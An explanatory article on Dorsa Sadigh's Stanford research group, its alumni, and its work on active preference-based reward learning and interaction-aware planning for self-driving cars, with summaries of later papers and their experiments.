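# Dorsa Sadigh's students and the spread of preference-based learning

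## Who trained with Dorsa Sadigh, and where are they now?

Dorsa Sadigh is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how robots can learn from people and act safely around them. Two papers she co-wrote as a doctoral student shaped much of the work that followed. In 2016, she and her co-authors planned a self-driving car's movements by predicting how a nearby human driver would react to them. In 2017, they described how a machine can learn what a person wants by asking them to choose between pairs of options. By August 2026, thirteen people had finished a doctorate or a postdoc in her Stanford research group. Some now run their own laboratories, and others went to AI companies, robotics firms and trading firms.

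### From Berkeley to Stanford

Sadigh earned a bachelor's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2017 at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the *Dorsa Sadigh* page of Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. By her own account in Stanford Engineering's *Dorsa Sadigh* profile, she spent the first three years of her doctorate on verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove algorithms correct. Her lab wanted to know whether it was possible to prove that an autonomous car would be safe. She came to think that the people near the car were one of the biggest obstacles, because such a proof requires some model of how human drivers behave and how the car changes their behaviour.

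Anca Dragan, a specialist in human-robot interaction, joined the Berkeley faculty near the end of Sadigh's doctorate, and the two began to work together. Sadigh wrote both founding papers at Berkeley, before her Stanford group existed, with Dragan, the control theorist Shankar Sastry and the verification researcher Sanjit Seshia. Her Stanford students extended the methods that the four of them had developed there. Sadigh's earlier advisers and mentors had all been men, and she recalls that watching Dragan build a research group first made her think that she could become a professor too.

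Sadigh joined the Stanford faculty in 2017. Her group there is called ILIAD, short for the Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group (Computer Vision News, 2021). She is now an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, on partial leave from 1 June 2025 to 31 May 2027, according to Stanford University's profile *Dorsa Sadigh*. Before her leave began, she co-authored *Gemini Robotics* (Abeyruwan, Ainslie and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's March 2025 report on AI models that control robots. Her 2025 speaker biography for the *Early Career Spotlight* at Robotics: Science and Systems also described her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

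### The basic ideas

A robot that plans its own behaviour needs a way to tell good behaviour from bad. Engineers usually supply a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour so that the robot can prefer whatever scores higher. In this field, the rule usually scores a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving or one reach of a robot arm. A simple reward function for driving might add points for progress along the road and subtract points for drifting out of the lane or coming close to other cars. Choosing the weights for these factors is harder than listing them, because few people could say how many metres of clearance they would give up to arrive a second sooner. With the wrong weights, a car will follow others too closely or drive too slowly.

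One way round the problem is to have the person demonstrate what they want by driving the car or guiding the arm. An algorithm then looks for reward functions under which that demonstration would have scored well. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. The method has two well-known weaknesses. First, many different reward functions can fit the same demonstration. For example, someone who drives down an empty road reveals nothing about how much clearance they like. Second, a robot arm with many joints is awkward to steer, so a clumsy demonstration may reflect the person's skill with the controls more than their wishes.

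Comparisons are easier for people to give than demonstrations. The robot, or a simulation of it, shows two trajectories, and the person picks the better one. Someone who could never guide the arm smoothly through a kitchen can still tell which of two reaches came too close to the glasses. Learning from these choices is called preference-based learning, and each question put to the person is a query. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration may contain hundreds of small decisions. A learner that picks its queries at random will therefore waste many of them, for example on pairs that differ in nothing the person cares about. In active learning, the learner chooses its own queries so that it needs fewer, and the 2017 paper's main contribution was a rule for choosing them.

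People also answer inconsistently, so a learner should not treat a single choice as proof. The usual remedy is the softmax choice model, which turns rewards into probabilities:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Here R(A) is the reward of trajectory A, and exp is the exponential function. If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every trajectory's reward doesn't change the predictions.

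The learner then uses the formula to infer the reward function from the person's choices. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two candidate reward functions, one that scores A higher by 1 and another that scores B higher by 1. If the person picks A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first candidate to 73% and lowers that of the second to 27%. Further answers update these probabilities, so later answers can correct the effect of a mistaken one.

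Doubling every reward in the model makes it predict more consistent choices, so a learner cannot tell from the answers alone whether someone cares a great deal or answers carefully. The model also treats human error as random noise around the person's real preference, which is doubtful where risk is involved, since people tend to misjudge gambles in systematic ways. Three of Sadigh's trainees, Minae Kwon, Erdem Bıyık and Dylan Losey, worked on that problem with her in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a paper on robots that work with risk-aware people. According to Bıyık's CV, the paper won an honourable mention at that year's main conference on human-robot interaction.

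Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models such as those behind chatbots, uses the same ideas. People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to the choices (commonly with the same softmax formula), and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. In RLHF the reward function is usually a large neural network, and there can be many thousands of comparisons. Robotics researchers who hope to learn from a few dozen comparisons have more reason to choose their queries carefully.

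### Thirteen alumni and where they went

Stanford ILIAD's *People* page lists ten doctoral graduates and three former postdocs, with a next position for each. For Bıyık, it lists the faculty job he started in 2023, after a year as a postdoc at Berkeley.

| Next post listed | Alumni, with years in the group |
|---|---|
| University faculty | Erdem Bıyık, University of Southern California (2017–2022); Dylan Losey, Virginia Tech (postdoc, 2019–2020); Yuchen Cui, UCLA (postdoc, 2022–2024) |
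| Anthropic | Minae Kwon (2018–2023); Andy Shih (2019–2024) |
| Google DeepMind | Priya Sundaresan (2021–2026); Shuang Li (postdoc, 2024–2025) |
| Robotics firms | Suneel Belkhale, Figure AI (2020–2025); Jennifer Grannen, Walden Robotics (2021–2026) |
| Toyota Research Institute | Siddharth Karamcheti (2019–2025) |
| Cursor, a maker of AI coding software | Joey Hejna (2021–2026) |
| Finance | Zhangjie Cao, JQinvestments (2018–2022); Mengxi Li, Citadel Securities (2018–2023) |

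Five of the thirteen had a second Stanford adviser. Karamcheti also worked with Percy Liang, for instance, and Shih with Stefano Ermon. Not everyone in the group studied preferences. In her 2025 talk at Robotics: Science and Systems, Sadigh spoke about generalist robot policies, which are single models that control a robot across many tasks, and about collecting demonstrations through crowdsourcing. The recent papers on Stanford ILIAD's publication list include work on dexterous manipulation and on evaluating such policies. A 2026 graduate may have learned quite different things from Sadigh than Bıyık did after arriving in 2017.

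The table also leaves out the master's students, undergraduates and visitors, eleven of whom went on to doctoral programmes at other universities. One of them, Vivek Myers, wrote papers on reward learning with Bıyık and Sadigh before leaving for a doctorate at Berkeley.

Karamcheti has since become the fourth of the thirteen to take a faculty post. After the Toyota Research Institute, he led autonomy research at Walden Robotics, according to Georgia Tech's *Siddharth Karamcheti* page, and he is now an assistant professor at Georgia Tech. Walden, which was also Grannen's first employer, is a Toyota spin-out that builds wheeled humanoids for factories, according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*.

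His plans for the new lab keep a person in the loop. In Georgia Tech's *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together*, published in August 2026, he argues that raising a robot's success rate from 95% to 99% takes far more data than raising it from 90% to 95%. He would deploy the robot at 95%, keep a person nearby, and have the robot ask for help and learn from the answer. He has yet to show that this works better than collecting the extra data. Like active learning, his approach assumes that a well-timed question can replace a good deal of training data.

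The older alumni who became faculty have begun to graduate their own students. Sumedh Sontakke was the first to finish a doctorate with Bıyık at the University of Southern California (USC), with a May 2024 dissertation on foundation models for robots, and then went to Amazon. Ayush Jain followed in December 2024, Jesse Zhang in June 2025 and Anthony Liang in June 2026, according to USC LiraLab's *Publications* page. The lab's *People* page lists at least one other adviser for each of the four, so they are not purely Bıyık's students, and their link to Sadigh is weaker still.

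Liang's dissertation, on learning efficiently from natural human guidance, seems closest to Bıyık's work at Stanford. Liang was a lead author of *Robometer* (2026), which trains general-purpose reward models for robots from comparisons between trajectories. He then joined the Toyota Research Institute, a year after Karamcheti.

Losey, now an associate professor of mechanical engineering, supervised his first two doctoral students, Ananth Jonnavittula and Soheil Habibian, from 2020 to 2024. According to Virginia Tech Collab's *People* page, Jonnavittula went next to Foundation and Habibian to Apple. Jonnavittula works on humanoid robots at Foundation. Jonnavittula's *About me* page lists a co-authored 2022 paper on robots whose questions also show the person what the robot has learned so far. In the 2017 method, queries only gave the robot information. Heramb Nemlekar, a former postdoc in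 Losey's lab, now has a faculty post at California State University, Northridge.

### Influence in both directions

Some of these people knew the subject before they met Sadigh. Losey was a visiting scholar at Berkeley in 2017, according to Virginia Tech's *Dylan Losey* page, and worked with Dragan on learning from physical corrections. A person pushes a robot arm while it is moving, and the robot treats the push as evidence about the reward function instead of as a disturbance to resist. Losey finished his doctorate at Rice University in 2018 and joined Sadigh the next year. In the abstract for a Stanford HAI seminar, Sadigh listed physical corrections, demonstrations and preferences as material for learning models of people. Losey may well have strengthened the group's work on corrections, though Sadigh could also have got the idea directly from Dragan.

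Cui, too, had published on active reward learning before she came to Stanford as a postdoc in 2022, so her later work in that area cannot be attributed to Sadigh's training alone.

Bıyık finished his doctorate at Stanford in June 2022 and spent the next year at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. There he worked on active reward learning under Dragan and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued that machines should remain uncertain about what people want. The three kept working together after he left, and in 2024 they published *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* with two co-authors. The paper addresses how a learner should choose its queries, a problem Sadigh and Dragan had worked on together seven years earlier.

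Training with Sadigh is the easiest evidence of her influence to document, but it is weak on its own. A former student's first job at Citadel Securities, for example, does not show that the firm uses preference queries. The evidence is stronger if researchers elsewhere adopt one of the group's rules for choosing queries and cite it, or build on APReL, the software library for active preference learning that Bıyık, Aditi Talati and Sadigh published in 2022. Sometimes two groups reach similar ideas independently, often because both drew on something older. For choices between two options, for instance, the softmax formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952, so its use in training a chatbot does not by itself show Sadigh's influence.

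## How does a robot learn a person's preferences by asking for comparisons?

The robot starts with a broad guess about the person's reward function. It then repeatedly picks a comparison that should narrow the guess, and revises the guess after each answer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues worked out this procedure for robots that choose among continuous movements, such as a car's path through traffic. Most later work in this line keeps the procedure but changes how the robot picks comparisons.

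### The 2017 method

An engineer first lists the features of a trajectory that a person might care about. In the driving tests there were five: keeping away from the edges of the road, staying in one lane, driving near the speed limit, pointing along the road and keeping clear of another car. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ₅

Each φ is the value of one feature for the trajectory, and each w is the weight the person gives that feature. Only the weights are unknown. If a passenger hates jerky braking but the engineer left braking off the list of features, the robot cannot represent that preference, however many questions it asks.

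The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. Multiplying all five weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory scores higher, so the robot considers only weight vectors of length one or less. Before the first question, it treats all of these vectors as equally likely. It approximates the distribution with a sample in which likelier weights appear more often.

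Next the robot chooses two trajectories, A and B, to show the person. The softmax formula gives the probability that the person will pick A under each candidate set of weights. If the person picks A, the robot multiplies each candidate's current probability by the probability of A under that candidate. The results add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the "volume" that the answer removed. The volume removal rule picks the pair that should remove the most. The 2017 version judges each pair by the answer that would remove less volume, so that the robot makes progress whichever answer the person gives.

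The robot searches for this pair by varying the car's steering and acceleration and the other car's movements, so both options are ones the car could really drive. After the person answers, the robot rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again, which completes Bayes' rule. Then it looks for the next pair.

Planning the best sequence of questions in advance would take far too much computation, so the method picks one question at a time. Sadigh and her co-authors proved that if the robot asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best strategy would, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. Removing 95% as much volume as the best strategy therefore takes at most about three times as many questions, ignoring errors from sampling and imperfect search.

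Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), reports a test of the method in a driving simulator. She gave a simulated person known weights and measured how closely the robot's guesses matched them, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 for a perfect match. She compared the method with two others. One drew two candidate weight vectors at random and showed the best trajectory for each, while the other actively chose its queries from a ready-made set. Sadigh's method did better than both (p < 0.0001 in each case), and after 200 questions its distribution over possible weights had settled close to the true ones.

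Building queries from scratch no longer had an advantage over using a ready-made set when Sadigh let the algorithms ask about any difference in features, without having to produce drivable trajectories. Building them seems to help mainly because good pairs are hard to find among physically possible movements.

In the user study, each person answered ten questions. The robot had a head start because it began from a reference distribution instead of a blank one. People then rated driving produced by the learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights, and they preferred the driving from the learned weights. But most people ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the method could capture individual taste. Sadigh blamed the features and the simulator. Ten answers may also have been too few to move the weights far from their shared starting point.

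Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, cut the time people spend waiting for the next question by generating varied queries in batches, ten at a time in their experiments. The robot needs more queries in total because it can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question.

### The flaw in volume removal

Under volume removal, a query that shows the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, a paper that Losey and Sadigh co-wrote, proved this. Let p be the robot's overall prediction that the person will pick A, averaged over all the candidate weights. For a choice between two options, their version of the rule comes to:

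volume removal score = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The score peaks at 0.5, when p is one half. Two identical trajectories always reach this peak, because the softmax formula assigns them equal chances whatever the weights are. The 2017 version, which uses the less helpful answer, also peaks when p is one half.

When a person chooses between two identical options, the update halves every candidate's probability, which counts as removing half the volume. But once the robot rescales the probabilities, the distribution is the same as before, so the robot has learned nothing. The 2017 guarantee concerns the volume removed, so it would hold even if the robot asked only questions like this.

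Volume removal had nevertheless worked reasonably well. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, which tends to stop at a locally good query before it reaches a pointless one. Near-identical options were still a problem. Suppose someone's preferred arm speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. The robot might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

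### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer given weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights exactly, which comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. Subtracting it lowers the score of questions the person would answer more or less at random. The best questions are those whose answers the robot can't predict and the person can give with confidence.

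Suppose a robot is learning the weight a person gives to one feature, which is either +2 or −2 with equal probability. If the robot shows two identical options, the person picks each half the time under either weight. Volume removal gives this query a score of 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The information gain is zero because both entropy terms are 1 bit.

If A now exceeds B by 1 in the feature, someone whose weight is +2 picks A about 88% of the time, and someone whose weight is −2 picks it about 12% of the time. The average is still one half, so the volume removal score is still 0.5. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is still 1 bit, but the person's own uncertainty has dropped to about 0.53 bits, so the information gain is about 0.47 bits. If the options differ by 2, the person chooses in line with their weight 98% of the time and the gain rises to about 0.87 bits, while the volume removal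 score stays at 0.5.

The new rule takes about as much computation as the old one and has a similar guarantee for information. It also lets the robot decide when to stop asking questions. If the designer sets a minimum information gain for each question, the robot should stop once no available question meets its minimum. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is the best stopping rule for a robot that uses information gain. The designer still has to decide how many bits of information justify taking a minute of the person's time.

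They compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. On each task, 100 simulated users with randomly drawn weights answered the questions. Information gain learned the weights faster on all four. It was still faster when the users could also answer "about equal", an option that stops identical trajectories from being a best query under volume removal. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain, especially early on.

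Fifteen people then tried the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a real Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the simulations they also saw the behaviour each rule had led to, and they preferred the result of information gain (p < 0.05). Everyone judged both rules, so the comparison is more precise than one would expect from such small groups.

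The second term in the formula is the weak point because it uses the softmax model to predict which questions people will find hard, and that model's account of human error is doubtful. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested learning a separate model for each user.

### Neural networks and general reward models

A weighted sum of hand-picked features is too simple for many tasks, and a neural network can represent much more. But to compute information gain, the robot has to draw many plausible reward functions and see where their predictions differ. This is quick when the reward function has five weights, but even a small network has thousands. Researchers have therefore often trained an ensemble of networks and used their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty, but training several networks is slow.

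In September 2026 Bıyık's laboratory at USC published PreferenceEKF, a method that needs less computation. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train one network briefly and find the directions in which its parameters moved most. They then let the network vary only along 200 of those directions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for updating an estimate as measurements arrive, revises the distribution over positions along those directions. The learner can then draw a hundred plausible networks with little computation and use them to compute information gain.

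Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating mazes, with 60 queries per task. Averaged over the tasks, it predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as four other methods. It trained about five times as fast as an ensemble and over 40 times as fast as the slowest method, which samples only the network's last layer. They also compared information gain with two other rules for choosing queries, and it was the only rule that matched or beat random querying for all five methods.

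The better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained controllers on the learned rewards, all the active methods performed about the same, equal to or slightly below a controller trained on the true reward. A computer generated most of the answers from the true reward, with added softmax noise. None of the methods predicted well on answers from crowd workers. Zhou and Biyik put this down to the workers having different preferences, whereas PreferenceEKF assumes a single annotator. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built on the largest networks.

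*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a project that Bıyık co-supervised, uses comparisons without asking people to make them. General-purpose reward models for robots usually learn from progress labels, which rise steadily from 0 at the start of a video of a successful demonstration to 1 at the end. A failed attempt is much harder to label, since the robot may get halfway, drop the object and begin again. But it is still clearly worse than a success, so the two can be compared.

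The team gathered over a million trajectories, many of them failures, from 21 kinds of robot and used them to train a vision-language model, which takes in both video and text. The model learns to estimate progress from the successful demonstrations. It also learns to pick the better of two videos, using pairs assembled by a program. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, some contain a video of the requested task and one of a different task, and others contain a normal video and one that runs partly backwards.

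Liang and colleagues then tested the model on 976 trajectories from three institutions, none of which were in its training data. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well its scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The best earlier model, RoboReward-4B, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so some of its lead comes from its larger dataset.

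Robometer's rewards also helped train real robots. One arm started with a 20% success rate at a simple task and reached 85% within 45 minutes of reinforcement learning, compared with 55% using RoboReward's rewards. Across the team's policy-learning experiments, success rates with Robometer were 2.4 to 4.5 times those with the best alternative. Each result was based on 20 trials.

Robometer's comparisons have right answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences. The model can detect whether a marker ended up in its holder, but it hasn't learned how much clearance a particular person wants. Because a program can generate as many comparisons as the team needs, a rule for choosing them carefully is largely unnecessary.

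### Use by other groups

Queries take more effort when the robot is an exoskeleton, because the user has to walk in every gait they judge. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) used information gain to map people's gait preferences in the Atalante, a powered lower-body exoskeleton. Caltech researchers led the project, and Bıyık and Sadigh were among the co-authors. The team varied the length and duration of the steps and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Users compared each gait with the previous one and also put it in a category such as bad, neutral or good. With four categories, a label can carry up to two bits of information, twice the maximum for a comparison.

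The labels also let the algorithm avoid gaits that it predicted the user would find unsafe or uncomfortable. In simulation, avoiding these gaits did not make its predictions for the remaining ones any worse. Li and colleagues then tested the system on three people without disabilities and found both shared and conflicting preferences. This was enough to show that the approach can work on a real device, but it provides little evidence about people with paralysis, for whom such exoskeletons are meant.

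In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) at MIT used the 2019 rule but changed what the robot believes before its first question. Their robot first learns from demonstrations. Someone teaching it to carry coffee might keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its conclusions about the second and assumes the third have weights near zero. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them.

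The standard method used for comparison applied the same rule but started from the uncorrected demonstrations. Across 20 simulated set-ups, starting from the corrected ones gave results that were on average 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, appeared after four questions in a set-up where the demonstrator had neglected two features.

In a study with twelve people, the corrected start and a short note telling people which feature to look at each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the results don't show what happens when the robot sorts them wrongly.

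*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, September 2026), from Stanford's mechanical engineering department, gives more reason to doubt information gain as a way to choose comparisons. Park and Collins studied assistive devices whose effects on a user are unknown until the user tries them, so a setting expected to give an informative comparison may have quite different effects from those predicted. Their rule, Boundary Lookahead, estimates how much a trial would improve both the robot's predictions of those effects and its model of the user's preferences. It favours trials that should help settle many close comparisons at once.

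Park and Collins tested the rules for choosing queries on 30 simulated users who cared about eight outcomes. Random querying needed 958 queries to reduce the error on held-out comparisons to 10%, information gain needed 563, and Boundary Lookahead needed 413. Information gain did worse than random querying on the easiest comparisons, where one option was much better than the other. It also needed more queries than random querying at the largest number of outcomes they tried. They suspect that information gain favors regions where candidate reward functions disagree only because there is little data. Bıyık himself co-wrote a critique of information gain in 2024.

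Park and Collins have not yet tried their rule on real people. They estimate that each query would take two minutes, so 413 queries would take almost 14 hours. However, about 50 queries were enough when they left the closest comparisons out of the test.

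## How does a car plan around its own effect on other drivers?

Self-driving cars have traditionally predicted where other cars will go and kept out of their way. Such a car may wait a long time to merge into dense traffic because its predictions don't include anyone making room for it. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a planner that takes other drivers' reactions into account, an approach known as interaction-aware planning. If the car starts to move into a lane, the driver behind will probably slow down, so the car can plan to use a gap that doesn't exist yet.

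### The 2016 planner

The planner needs a reward function for the human driver as well as one for the car. Sadigh and her co-authors learned the driver's in advance, by inverse reinforcement learning from one person's driving in a simulator. It was a weighted sum of driving features, as in the 2017 preference tests. On the road, the planner then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a candidate plan for the car's steering and acceleration over a short period.
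2. It predicts the driver's best response, meaning the actions that would earn the driver the highest reward if the car followed that plan.
3. It scores the outcome with the car's own reward function, and adjusts the plan until no small change improves the score.
4. It carries out only the first action, observes what happens and plans again.

In symbols, with u for a sequence of actions, R for a reward function, and the subscripts C and H for the car and the human:

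best response to u_C = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_C, u_H)

car's plan = the u_C that maximises R_C(u_C, best response to u_C)

Each time the planner changes the car's plan, the driver's best response changes too. Trying every plan would take too long, so the planner uses calculus instead. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to the driver's actions is zero. After a small change in the car's plan, the slope must also be zero at the new best response, and this condition gives a formula for how far the response will shift. The planner can then compute which small changes would help the car, including through the driver's response. This method runs in close to real time, but it may miss a better plan that is very different from the starting plan.

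The car's best action depends on what the other driver does, and vice versa, so the two are playing a game. In the full version of this game, neither player knows the other's reward function and each may try to influence the other. Sadigh's dissertation gives several reasons for not solving it: the computation is prohibitive, people don't solve such games when they drive, and the theory doesn't determine which of several possible equilibria to expect.

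The planner treats the interaction as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, in which the driver responds to the car's plan without trying to change it. This reduces the game to a planning problem for the car alone. The model also assumes that the driver can foresee what the car is about to do, which is plausible only over a short period. Sadigh acknowledged that the model would fail with adversarial drivers.

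### A merging example

As an illustration, suppose that merging safely is worth 10 to the car, a collision is worth −90 and waiting is worth 0. A planner that expects the car in the next lane to hold its speed will wait. One that is sure the driver will brake will merge. If the driver brakes with probability p, and there is a collision otherwise, the expected value of merging is:

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

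Merging therefore beats waiting only if p is above 90%. At 95% it is worth 5, and at 80% it is worth −10. The 2016 planner relies only on the driver's predicted best response, so in this example it would treat an 80% chance of braking as a certainty and merge, even though waiting is the better choice.

### What the car did, and how people reacted

A poster by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues shows how a car's model of the human driver changes its behavior. A car that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while a car that expects the human to brake merges in front. At a four-way stop, the car backs up slightly so that the other driver will go first. It also blocks two lanes to make a driver move into a third lane.

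The planner generated these manoeuvres itself, but in the user study the designers chose the effect on the driver. To make the car slow someone down, for example, they added a penalty that grew with the square of that person's speed. The planner reduced this penalty by having the car merge in front.

Ten people, each with at least two years' driving experience, used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simulator that showed the road from above. Sadigh compared how they drove around a car with the added goal and around one that only tried to avoid collisions and move fast.

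| Goal added to the car's reward | What the car did | Effect on drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Merged in front | Lower squared speed (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Move the driver left or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001), as intended |
| Have the driver cross first | Backed up at the junction | More drivers went first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

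The effects were clear, although real drivers didn't follow the model's predictions exactly. But the p-values come from many measurements of only ten people, so they are little help in estimating how much drivers in general vary. The study compared two goals for the car, so it doesn't show whether the planner drives better than a conventional one. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that the planner was more efficient than one that treats the human as a moving obstacle.

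### Finding out what kind of driver the other is

The 2016 planner used the same reward function for every driver, though some people brake for a merging car and others never do. In a companion paper, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had the car test the driver first. The car starts with a probability that the driver is attentive and a probability that they are distracted. The model of a distracted driver gives less weight to avoiding collisions. The car then maximises a combined reward:

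information gain + c × ordinary driving reward

Information gain here measures how much the car learns about the driver. The designer sets c, the weight given to driving well while the car learns. Bıyık and colleagues later used information gain to choose preference queries.

If the car stays in its lane, it learns little about whether another driver is paying attention, because the driver will probably carry on as before either way. If it edges into the driver's lane, an attentive driver will slow down or speed up to avoid it, while a distracted one may not react. The planner also produced two other ways to test a driver, braking in front of them and inching into a junction.

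Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. A car that probed them by nudging towards them identified their state more accurately than a car that only watched (p < 0.0001). But nudging towards a distracted driver is risky, and Sadigh found that the car's usual reward function wasn't enough to keep it safe. It sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car and even hit it. The team didn't test whether drivers would accept being probed, and noted that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

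### Errors in the driver model

The softmax model poorly predicts how people behave when they face risk, because it never makes the worse of two options the more likely choice, no matter how noisy the model is.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping would make them late and cost them a fee, while running a red light would cost $500. Most chose to stop when the light had a 95% chance of turning red, which was the better option. Most also chose to stop when the chance was 5%, although accelerating was then better on average.

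To predict such choices, Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. It replaces each reward R with a perceived value:

v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^β for losses

If α and β are below 1, people notice a given difference less when the amounts are large. If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains. The theory also adjusts the probabilities to account for how people can treat a small chance as larger than it is. This model predicted the answers better than the softmax model did (p < 0.001). All of the improvement came from the case where the light rarely turned red. When most people made the better choice, the two models did about equally well.

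The team then tested the model with a robot arm that helped people stack cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that used the softmax model predicted that they would build the unstable one and often reached for the same cup as they did. The ten participants finished sooner with the risk-aware robot (p < 0.05).

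These results show that a better model of human choice can help a robot cooperate, but nobody drove a car in the study. The experiments with people involved single decisions, and the robot needed to know the rewards and probabilities that each person faced. A merging car would have to estimate both within seconds and over a series of decisions.

Sadigh also examined how much error in the driver model the planner could tolerate. She let the driver's true reward for any trajectory differ from the learned one by up to δ, then searched for the driver's most harmful behaviour within that limit. She proved that this search amounts to checking every response whose learned reward is less than 2δ below the highest.

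In a simulated lane change, the car stayed safe until δ reached 0.11. At a junction, it became unsafe at 0.025, and the cars collided at 0.05. She then asked a person 100 comparison questions to estimate how wrong the learned model might be, and chose 0.1 as a reasonable limit. At that limit, the lane change would still be safe but the junction manoeuvre would not. The method can reveal a dangerous plan before the car uses it, but it doesn't make the plan safe.

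Another weakness is that drivers can't see the car's plan. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) deals with leader-follower games in which the follower has to infer the leader's strategy from repeated encounters. In such a game, a strategy that seems best in theory may work badly if people can't tell what it is. The experiment put people in a driving simulator at a T-junction, where an autonomous car might or might not yield.

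### What happens when people get used to the car

A driver who brakes the first time a car cuts in may not brake the tenth time. Losey and Sadigh worked on this problem with Annie Xie and others at Stanford in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020). Their robot learned a compact description of the other player's strategy and how that strategy changed in response to the robot's behaviour. It could then steer the other player towards strategies that suited the robot. The method beat the alternatives in several simulations and in a real game of air hockey.

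Losey's laboratory at Virginia Tech later tested how long the influence of a 2016-style planner lasts. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), the car's goal was to slow people down without a collision. Forty-five people chose their responses online and ten drove in a simulator. Each met the car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

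The car's influence faded over time, and by the end the online participants passed it more often and the drivers covered more distance (both p < 0.001). The drivers had practised to expert-level scores beforehand, so better driving skills probably don't explain the change. The online participants' choices changed significantly in every setting except the roundabout, perhaps because people rarely yielded there to begin with.

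Sagheb and colleagues proposed a planner that tracks both a person's current strategy and how the way they adapt changes over time. They showed that the 2016 planner is a simplified version of theirs, in which people always respond to the same behaviour in the same way. The full calculation is often too demanding, so they also built a simpler version for a drone that crossed paths with people walking through a room.

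The drone kept its influence by being hard to predict. Its reward included a bonus for leaving the person uncertain about its goals, so it switched at random between yielding early and yielding late. Eleven people encountered this drone and one with a leader-follower planner 25 times each. The unpredictable drone spent less time backing away from them (p < 0.001). In another study, 20 people drove alongside a simulated car 30 times in each of two settings, and the full planner kept its influence better than the older methods.

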